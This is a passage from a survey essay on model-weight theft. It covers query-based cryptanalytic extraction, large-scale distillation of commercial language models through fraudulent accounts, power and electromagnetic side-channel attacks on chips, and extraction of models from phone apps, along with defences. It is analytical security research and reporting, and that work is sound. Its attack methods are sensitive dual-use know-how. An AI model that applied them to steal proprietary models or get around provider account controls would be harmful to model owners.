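Some later work tries to recover more of the same layer. Most language models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches this sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the hidden vector. An attacker who fits this ellipse to the collected answers can narrow *G* from any invertible matrix to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They consider it infeasible for commercial models because the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width. Increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 would multiply the time by about 70 billion.

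Companies often store each weight of a large model in only 4 or 8 bits, which might also help an attacker. Of all the possible matrices *WG*, perhaps only one consists entirely of numbers the format allows, and finding it would give the attacker the owner's actual weights. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general.

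In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) needed to see only which token the model chose. Adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, so earlier attacks could recover only the differences between scores. But computers store numbers with gaps that double at each power of two, so the absolute size of the scores can affect whether a biased token wins a near tie. Chen and Gong used this to recover a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries, and to extract the whole 512 × 64 final layer of a small model, again up to an unknown *G*. They propose preventing this by subtracting the largest score from all the others before adding the biases.

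None of these attacks reaches the layers underneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the outputs often don't contain the information an attacker would need. In its toy model, the inputs to one hidden matrix varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so an owner could change 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 parameters without altering any output. This rules out an exact copy of that matrix, but it seems less of an obstacle to piracy, since a pirate doesn't need weights that never affect an answer.

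The biggest advance came at the end of 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a functionally equivalent copy of a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. A block combines attention, which lets each token draw on others in the text, with a feed-forward network of the kind described in the previous section. Their largest block had 1,049,088 parameters, about ten times as many as the near-perfect copies of digit classifiers. The attack needed less than half a query per parameter because each query returned 256 numbers. It also worked when the block computed in 16-bit arithmetic, with a relative error below 1%, so low precision may protect models less than earlier results suggested.

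Zheng and colleagues built these blocks for the experiment, knew their architecture, and could feed them any vectors. A customer of a commercial model can only send tokens and see output that has passed through every block. LLaMA 7B has 32 blocks of about 200 million parameters each. Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack by Lin and others that recovers several layers at once, but it works on small synthetic models and requires access to the model's internal vectors at 128-bit precision. Nobody has yet shown an attack that recovers even one inner block of a commercial language model through its API.

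### Training on the answers

Imitation avoids all of these difficulties because a pirate who trains a surrogate doesn't try to recover the owner's parameters. *Knockoff Nets*, by Orekondy and colleagues (2019), is the standard example for image classifiers. The attackers queried the victim model with photographs from public collections, without knowing its training data or architecture, and trained a "knockoff" on the labels and probabilities it returned. *CloudLeak*, whose two-dollar copy of a traffic-sign classifier appears in the first section, reduced the number of queries by choosing pictures near the boundary between two labels, where an answer reveals more.

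With language models the usual name is distillation. Developers originally used it to compress their own models, training a small "student" on the outputs of a large "teacher". If the teacher answers a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

−[ log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … ]

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The teacher's parameters don't appear in the formula, and the student can have a different size and architecture. In practice the student is usually a capable language model already, so the teacher's answers need only improve it at particular tasks.

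A teacher model's outputs are more useful for training a student model when they include its reasoning, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. This is one reason companies hide the reasoning their models write before answering. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

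Distillation is hard to detect because each query can look like ordinary use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as a traffic-monitoring problem, since the evidence builds up only over many requests. A distiller can respond by spreading requests over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing this. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an honest heavy user could easily reach.

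### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly accessed the models through official APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide the customer's identity, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

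The agencies are most specific about which models each company used, listing 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot. They also list the skills taken, such as legal work, software engineering and mathematics. They say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. The paragraphs on these two companies include no account records or sample queries that an outsider could check.

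Some details also give reason to treat the lists with some caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. DeepSeek's later versions of V3 may explain part of this, but the printed dates can't all be right. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations based on their own records.

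The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. Yet developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a small part of the total. Those tokens could still matter a great deal, because the agencies say the companies used them in the later stages of training, which require much less data. The volume alone doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to the finished models.

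ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The next day, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and its commerce ministry said they had no basis in fact or law. In its statement, which Sinocism published in translation as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused the United States of a double standard because American companies distil Chinese models too.

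The last point has some support. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But the ministry itself says that Chinese developers offer their open models for this kind of use, whereas the American companies are complaining about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

### How close do surrogates come?

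On narrow tasks, a surrogate can come very close to its victim's accuracy, as those in *CloudLeak* did. Agreement with the victim is harder to achieve. Even the improved copies that Biswas and colleagues made of two small image classifiers agreed with the originals little more than half the time.

The evidence for large language models is much looser. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) also reports his view that these models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Moonshot doesn't mention distillation, but it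 concedes that Kimi K3 has "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its announcement as quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The gap may not matter to many customers, since a million output tokens cost $15 for K3 and $50 for Fable, according to Fortune.

None of this measures how well distillation works, because K3 is also the product of Moonshot's own data, engineering and computing. Isolating the effect of Claude's answers would require training K3 again without them. Test scores measure accuracy rather than how closely one model matches another, so similar scores are weaker evidence of copying than frequent agreement on unusual errors would be.

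### Is a surrogate a pirated copy?

Security researchers generally classify surrogate training as theft. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define model extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, whether or not the parameters match. The argument for this view is mostly economic, since the imitator gets much of the benefit of the owner's work without the costs. The imitator also holds every parameter of the new model, so they can sell it, alter it or remove its safeguards, as they could with a stolen file. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate. Fortune (2026) reports that the company objects when competitors use it to gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

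The opposing argument starts from the fact that the owner's parameters never left the server. The imitator learned from answers that the owner chose to sell, much as a new employee might learn from an expert's reports. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global (2026), the signatories urged policymakers not to confuse a common way of building models with taking data without authorisation. Caixin Global also cites a Chinese specialist in intellectual property who thinks American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

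CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that AI companies complaining about distillation also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A company that defends training on other people's text as learning will find it harder to call training on its own model's text copying.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate how the imitator got the answers from what they built with them. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is fraud or breach of contract, whatever happens to the answers afterwards. A student model trained without permission is technically the same kind of object as one trained with permission. It therefore seems more accurate to call the unauthorised student an illicit imitation than a stolen model, although the owner may lose just as many customers to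 it.

Because a watermark in the owner's weights doesn't reach a surrogate, the owner would need one carried in the model's answers, and researchers have designed some watermarks for this. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, though the aim is to make the answers less useful for training. A pirate who wants the owner's actual parameters has to get them from the machine that runs the model or the file that stores them.

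## Can weights be recovered from power use and electromagnetic emissions?

A chip stores numbers as bits, and changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes a little energy. The chip's power use therefore depends slightly on the numbers it processes, and so does the weak electromagnetic field around it. Someone close to the chip can record either signal while the network runs; this recording is called a trace. Cryptographers showed in the 1990s that traces from smart cards could reveal secret keys. The same methods can reveal weights because a network, like a cipher, repeatedly combines known inputs with fixed secret numbers.

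Owners are most at risk when their network runs inside a product they sell, such as a camera, drone or car, because a pirate can buy one and take it apart. Power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal a neuron's scale and its position in its layer, which queries cannot. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes the numbers inside the chip and so changes the measured traces. The time at which the chip computes a neuron shows its position in the layer. In principle, an attacker can therefore use these measurements to make an exact copy.

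### How correlation power analysis works

A chip calculates a neuron's total in steps. At each step, it multiplies the next input *x* by its weight *w* and adds the product to a running sum *z*. The attacker knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights, so *w* is the only unknown in that step.

The attacker tries every plausible value of *w*. For each one, they calculate what the new sum would be for many different inputs, and use its bits to predict how much power the chip would draw. Most attacks use one of two formulas for this:

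HW(*v*) = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

HD(*u*, *v*) = HW(*u* ⊕ *v*)

Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the bits of *v*, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. HW, the Hamming weight, counts the bits set to 1 and suits chips whose data lines return to zero before each instruction. HD, the Hamming distance, counts the bits that flip when *v* overwrites *u*. If a sum changes from 5 (0101 in binary) to 8 (1000), the Hamming weight of the new sum is 1 and the Hamming distance is 3.

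The attacker then calculates the correlation between each guess's predictions and the measured power. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The guess with the highest correlation is probably the right weight.

Suppose the running sum is 5, the secret weight is 3, and the chip uses about 10 units of power plus 2 for each bit set to 1. The table compares three guesses.

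| Input *x* | Measured power | Set bits if *w* = 3 | Set bits if *w* = 5 | Set bits if *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

Six traces are enough here because the noise is small. On a real chip, noise from the rest of the circuit can easily hide the effect of one sum, so the attacker may need thousands or millions of traces before the right guess stands out.

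The running sum also helps the attacker tell weights apart. If it were 0, weight guesses of 3 and 6 would predict the same power for every input, because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. The first weight in a sum is therefore harder to identify than the later ones.

The method is practical because it recovers weights one at a time. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, but two together have about 4.3 billion combinations. If the attacker can isolate each weight, the number of guesses grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

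### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, used this method on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances and sensors. They did not need to know the architecture in advance. On a trace, each neuron appears as a run of multiplications followed by its activation function (the fixed function applied to the total), so they could count the neurons by eye. They identified the function by its timing. On the simpler chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax about 814. To find where a layer ended, they tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, first assuming that it received the network's inputs, then the outputs of the neurons already recovered. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.

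The researchers searched for weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, using 1,000 traces for each test on the simpler chip. This was enough to reconstruct a whole network, and the attacker only needed to know the inputs. But the networks were tiny, and the deepest had three hidden layers with 6, 5 and 5 neurons.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight. They first ran 500 random networks on a microcontroller and recorded 50,000 traces to build a statistical profile, or template, of the power use for each number of set bits. They then loaded the target network and looked for the weight that best explained its traces. With 171 traces they found the right value in 99% of trials, and with 263 or more they always did.

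Fillo and colleagues attacked a single weight in a toy network, and it was the easiest one to attack because it multiplies an input that the attacker chooses. They knew the architecture and made the templates on the same board they later attacked. A real attacker would have to make them on a different board, which may not leak in quite the same way.

Other groups recovered weights from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can configure. Some attacked binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. According to the survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), one of these attacks requires knowing the architecture and details of the hardware implementation.

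Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder targets because they do many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) were apparently the first to recover weights from a GPU by physical measurement. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which run neural networks in robots and cameras. First they studied the compiled program to learn the order in which the GPU adds up its products. Then they changed one weight at a time on an identical board to find where to hold the probe and when each weight affected the signal. Finally, they ran the correlation analysis on the target.

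The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5 million parameters. On the older board, which used 16-bit weights, they report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. This took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. On the newer board, which used 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer with at most 3 million traces. They could not recover the second layer's weights because the GPU adds four products in a single instruction, so they would have had to guess four weights together.

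Horvath and colleagues needed about six minutes of computing per 16-bit weight. At that rate, the whole network would take nearly 60 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. They concluded that a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. The attacker must also know the architecture, and the weights recovered in the experiment were random numbers, not part of a working model.

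*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) describes a more efficient attack. A GPU runs its calculations in groups that multiply the same weight by several inputs at once. BarraCUDA modelled the power use of one calculation and treated the others as noise, while Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips for all the calculations that share a weight. This recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces per weight, both far below BarraCUDA's millions. For one weight, combining three moments from each trace reduced the number to about 10,000. The attacker still had to know the architecture and set three of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result at a time.

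Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights leak at a distance, by placing an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU, behind glass, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The GPU combines eight weights in each step, and they assumed they already knew seven. After 2 million traces, they ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight. The right value came first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Some information therefore escapes, but without the seven known weights an attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion. The researchers describe the practical use as limited.

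Recovering the architecture is much easier than recovering weights. *TPUXtract* (2024) presents an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running networks on small devices. The attack recovers the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. It recovers no weights, so AlphaGalileo's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, overstates the result in claiming that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". The attack could supply the architecture that attacks such as BarraCUDA require in advance.

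An attacker may not need physical access to learn some details of a model's architecture. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's software shows to ordinary cloud customers. A language model's power use rises in steps as it writes each word, and *Energon* could use such patterns to identify the model's family and estimate its number of layers. But the software gave only about seven readings per second, compared with 10 billion from BarraCUDA's oscilloscope. Seven is far too few to pick out a single multiplication, so for now recovering weights still requires equipment near the chip.

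### Why a deep network is harder to read than a cipher key

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested BarraCUDA and found that it needs more traces for deep layers than for shallow ones. Horvath and colleagues had expected it to need no more. Three of the five BarraCUDA researchers took part in the new study, so it partly corrects their own work.

The experiments simulated trained image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, who could see the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running sum, with no noise. The attacker also knew the architecture and didn't have to recover the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale values between the other layers. The attacker recovered the weights in order and used each one to calculate the next sum, so mistakes could carry forward. The table shows how many traces the attacker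 needed before the copy was as accurate as the original. It includes AES, the most widely used cipher, for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Secret numbers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

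These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of millions of queries in the deepest attacks on raw outputs, because each trace contains a reading for every weight in the network. But the number of traces needed rose with depth, which should worry an attacker. ResNet-18 has about as many weights as VGG-11 but is deeper, and ten times as many traces were not enough to recover it. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to approximate the second layer well, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000.

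Qaiss and colleagues found two causes of the attacker's mistakes in the deep layers. The first is that a classifier gradually discards information that doesn't help it choose a label. By the deep layers, many different pictures produce the same few values, often zeros, so several guesses for a weight predict the same power use. Ciphers are easier to attack because every step produces values that look random, which gives the attacker many different sums to compare. The second cause is the use of random inputs in earlier attacks, which makes the problem worse. With ordinary photographs, the attacker made far fewer mistakes in the deep layers.

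Tests on random weights are misleading too. When Qaiss and colleagues drew the weights from −5 to 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values computed in each layer grew until they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. With a standard initialisation, they shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on, although it did much better on the trained network.

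The other cause is rounding. The gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers grows with their size, and between 8 and 16 it is 1/128. Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5. The chip rounds the exact result, 8.05, to 8.046875. Every weight from about 0.43 to 0.51 gives the same rounded sum, so an attacker cannot distinguish them from this trace. Other inputs will rule out most of these weights, but running sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and the last weights in a long sum may have almost no visible effect. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with its nearest neighbours. The correct weight and its neighbours gave the same result on about half the inputs for the second weight in a sum, and on nearly all inputs for the last weights in the longest sums.

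This is why exact recovery failed even for the small classifier, where some weights were still wrong after 150,000 noise-free traces. But a weight that the attacker can't distinguish from its neighbour usually has little influence on the network. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding removed the difference from more than 80% of the running sums within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors by turning every negative total into zero, whether or not the total is exactly right. So the copy made with 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. It was also as useful as an exact copy for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the victim misclassifies them.

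An approximate copy of this kind keeps the owner's neurons in their original order and close to their original scale, unlike the functionally equivalent copies that queries produce. This difference matters a good deal for a watermark in the weights.

Noise makes these attacks harder. When the noise was typically four times the effect of one bit, the attack on the small classifier needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 16 times, even 800,000 were not enough. To find a realistic level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted the noise until a simulated version of the BarraCUDA experiment succeeded about as often as the real one. The noise was then 850 times the effect of one bit. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 without correcting the attacker's mistakes along the way. With 12.24 million traces, the attacker got 33.9% of the first layer's weights right and 1.74% of the second layer's.

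This is strong evidence against BarraCUDA's estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do, but it doesn't show that physical extraction is hopeless. The noise estimate is indirect and describes one measurement setup. The simulated attacker used only one position in each picture to recover each weight, while Kraken gained a lot from combining several uses of the same weight. The simulation also covered only floating-point networks. Many small devices use 8-bit integers, whose sums don't lose small differences to rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues think such networks may be easier to attack. Nobody seems to have tested this on a deep trained network.

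### Can an attacker manage with fewer weights?

*Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, addresses the problem of scale by targeting only the weights that a company adds to an open model. Many companies adapt an open language model instead of training one from scratch, often with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. Only *B* and *A* are secret, and the pirate can download the rest. A *W* with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million weights, while *B* and *A* may have only 32,768 between them.

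By this argument, an attacker has much less to steal, and it probably applies to many commercial models. But companies usually add LoRA matrices to many layers, so the attacker would have to work through the deep ones, where variety is low. The attacker also can't isolate a weight by setting inputs to zero, because a language model converts each token into a fixed vector. Horvath and colleagues estimate that each weight would take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, which they consider practical for an attacker with enough computing power. Their demonstration avoided this search by assuming that seven of the eight weights were already known. Nobody has yet extracted a complete set of LoRA weights this way.

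A pirate could also recover the first few layers and train the others. Qaiss and colleagues note that the attacker can tell where recovery breaks down, because the best guess is no longer clearly ahead of the rest. They kept the layers before that point and trained new ones after it on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. This also worked for ResNet-18, though in the noise-free simulation. Since only some of the layers are copied, whether the resulting model contains the owner's watermark may depend on which layers carry it.

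*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) uses electromagnetic traces only to find out whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, and recovers the weights piece by piece from the output labels using cryptanalysis. The traces save much of the work in label-only attacks, which have to find the bends in the network's function and match each one to a neuron. The probe also has to distinguish only two states per neuron instead of thousands of possible weight values, so small rounding errors should matter much less.

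Coqueret and colleagues used their copies to make adversarial examples, and 95.8% and 96.7% of these also fooled the original networks, which indicates that the copies behave much like the originals. But the weights come from labels, which don't reveal a neuron's scale, so the copies are at best functionally equivalent. The method also extended cryptanalysis to networks that are not fully connected, though this may no longer require physical measurements. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, attack convolutional networks with labels alone.

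### Hiding the signal

Device makers can borrow most of their defences from cryptography. One is shuffling, in which the chip performs the multiplications within a layer in a different random order each time, so the attacker cannot tell which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. *BlackJack* (2023) proposes hardware for shuffling and reports a test against the CSI-NN attack. The original attack produced copies that lost less than 1% of accuracy. With shuffling, the weights recovered from one network gave a copy that was right only 11.7% of the time.

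Masking goes further and changes the numbers the chip computes with. Suppose a chip uses 8-bit integers that wrap around at 256. For every calculation, it picks a new random number *r*, splits the weight *w* into *w* − *r* and *r*, and multiplies the input *x* by each part separately. Each part looks random on its own, so neither one's power use reveals *w*, but the two products still add up to *w* · *x*.

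In this simple version, masking doubles the number of multiplications and requires a constant supply of random numbers. ReLU adds more work because the chip must find the sign of the total without ever putting the two parts together. Batina and colleagues expected a substantial loss of speed, and Horvath and colleagues warn in *BarraCUDA* that real-time systems may not be able to tolerate it. An attacker can still get around masking by combining readings from the moments when the chip handles each part, though this takes more traces. Kraken's method of combining several moments comes from attacks of this kind.

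BarraCUDA also suggests a defense with much less overhead for 16-bit networks. A GPU normally starts each sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, from about 4 billion combinations instead of 65,536.

Many of these measures cannot be added to a chip already on the market. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, explain that shuffling assumes a chip that does its multiplications one by one, while GPUs and TPUs do many at once, and that masking needs special circuits. They propose instead that the owner train several versions of each layer and the device pick one version of each at random for every input. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 59,049 possible networks, all with about the same accuracy. On Google's Edge TPU, the best configuration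 reduced the leakage below the usual detection threshold in most of the network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. However, model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions.

Metal shielding would stop an antenna across the room, but not someone who has bought the device and can remove the shield. When told of the BarraCUDA attack, Nvidia recommended preventing physical access, which is difficult for a product sold in shops. All these defences also address only leaks from the chip's calculations. A pirate who has opened the device would probably first check whether they can copy the weights directly from its memory.

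## Can weights be read out of memory, hardware links and users' devices?

Often the pirate has already downloaded the file that contains the weights and doesn't need to open the device. Many phone apps run their neural networks on the phone, which works without an internet connection and keeps the user's photographs private, but this means the app must include the whole model. The weights then move from storage to memory, and on to the chip that does the calculations. Attackers have found ways to read at least something at each stage.

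### Models inside phone apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google's store and two Chinese ones, and found 1,468 that contained models. To see which models were encrypted, they scored how evenly the byte values in each file were spread, on a scale with a maximum of 8. Encryption makes all 256 values about equally common, so encrypted files score very close to 8, while ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone who unpacked one of these apps had an exact copy. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%.

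Later studies found even less encryption. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) counted 520 encrypted models and reports this as 0.25% of the total, but it would be 2.2% of the 23,466 models mentioned elsewhere in the paper. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, found 21 encrypted models among 1,366 in 403 apps from Google's store. These samples are too different to show that encryption became rarer. Huang and colleagues looked only at models in the TensorFlow Lite format, and Google's store already had the lowest rate of protection in 2020. Some of the models may also not be worth protecting, since the 2022 study found 175 apps that had just renamed a public one.

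Google itself has shipped a model this way. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, examined the Android service that blurs nude pictures in Google Messages. On a Pixel 6 phone, they found its image classifier in an ordinary unencrypted file. The weights were 8-bit whole numbers, a common way to save memory on phones. The conversion from a trained weight *w* to a stored number *q*, and back again, is

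*q* = round(*w*/*s* + *z*)  and  *w* ≈ *s* · (*q* − *z*)

where the file also contains the step size *s* and the offset *z*. If *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 3, a weight of 0.513 becomes 29, and the attacker calculates 0.52 from it. The error is at most half a step, unless the weight was too large for the 8-bit range. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the network on the phone and the version they rebuilt, which they could then use to find small changes to a picture that fool the filter.

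A pirate who copies such a file gets the exact weights the owner shipped, but not the more precise ones from training. A watermark in the weights of a phone app's model therefore has to survive the owner's rounding, even if the pirate changes nothing.

Encrypting the model file gives limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model to run it, and the app is running on the pirate's phone. Sun and colleagues looked for decrypted models in the memory of running apps. They analysed 82 cases and got the model to run in 29; some of the other apps required a local bank account or phone number to reach that point. They extracted the model in 18 of the 29 cases (62%, though they print 66%). The same models appeared in 347 apps. One lending app had encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. With an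 improved method, Huang and colleagues extracted 19 of their 21 encrypted models, compared with 7 extracted with the 2020 method.

This kind of theft is slow, though. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on on-device models (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), somebody has to get each app to use its model, and the attacker must know how the model is laid out in memory, whereas unprotected files can be collected by the thousand. Even with a copy, the attacker may have to work out what the model's inputs and outputs mean.

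Ren, Zuo and colleagues, in *DeMistify*, avoided that last problem by leaving the model inside the app. Their tool finds the code that runs the model and calls it with inputs the pirate chooses. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, including most of those that stored their models in a custom format. The pirate gets free use of the model but not a full-parameter copy, because the app's own code still reads the model. A trigger-set watermark would survive intact, since the pirate is running the original model.

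Copying a model can save a large licence fee. According to Sun and colleagues, the face-recognition company Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for an offline licence. The researchers contacted 12 major companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak, and another hadn't known what harm a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these companies was waiting for better hardware. The fifth had already encrypted its models and began looking for stronger protection.

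### Marking models that are already in use

Most app developers don't watermark their models, and many wouldn't know how. Huang and colleagues propose that the app store watermark the models in the apps developers submit. Their tool, THEMIS, adds a trigger-set watermark, which lets the store later test a suspicious app by showing it pictures stamped with a secret pattern.

The difficulty is that a TensorFlow Lite file is made for running a network and can't be edited or trained in the usual way. THEMIS first rebuilds the file in a form that can be edited. It then runs the stamped pictures through the network and records the numbers that enter and leave one layer, usually the last. If *X* holds the inputs to that layer and *Y* its outputs, then *Y* = *XW* + *b*. In each row of *Y*, THEMIS swaps the score of the correct label with the score of a chosen wrong one, giving *Y*′. It then solves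 for weights that produce the swapped scores:

*W*′ = *X*⁺(*Y*′ − *b*)

*X*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *X*, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists. The calculation needs one pass through the network and no training.

How well this works depends on the pictures available to the store. When it had plenty of data like the developer's, the marked networks gave the secret answer on 93% to 99% of stamped pictures and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When it had to make up its own pictures, they gave the secret answer on 80% to 90%, and one network lost almost 13 points of accuracy, which few developers would accept. Huang and colleagues successfully marked 327 of 403 real apps.

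Huang and colleagues' tests of robustness are less convincing. They tried to remove the watermark only by training surrogates on the marked model's answers, because they argue that the read-only format rules out other methods, such as pruning or further training. But THEMIS itself makes the models editable, and Guyomard and colleagues turned SafetyCore's model into one that supports training. Huang and colleagues would restrict their tool to authorised app stores, but they have also published its code. So we should assume that a pirate who takes a model from an app can change every weight. The store also can't mark copies that people have already downloaded, so a pirate with an old version of the app has a model without a watermark.

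### Sharing a computer with the victim

When the model runs on a server, the pirate can't simply unpack it. But cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, and the pirate may be one of those customers.

*Cache Telepathy*, described in the first section, is an attack of this kind. Nayan and colleagues add that it requires the attacker and the victim to share a segment of main memory, while a later attack called GANRED does not. Timing can reveal the architecture on phones too. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of 61 studies, describes an attack that timed each operation on a phone's GPU. It identified every architecture correctly when the software used fixed settings, and 97.2% of them when the owner had disguised the names of the operations. None of these timing attacks recovers weights.

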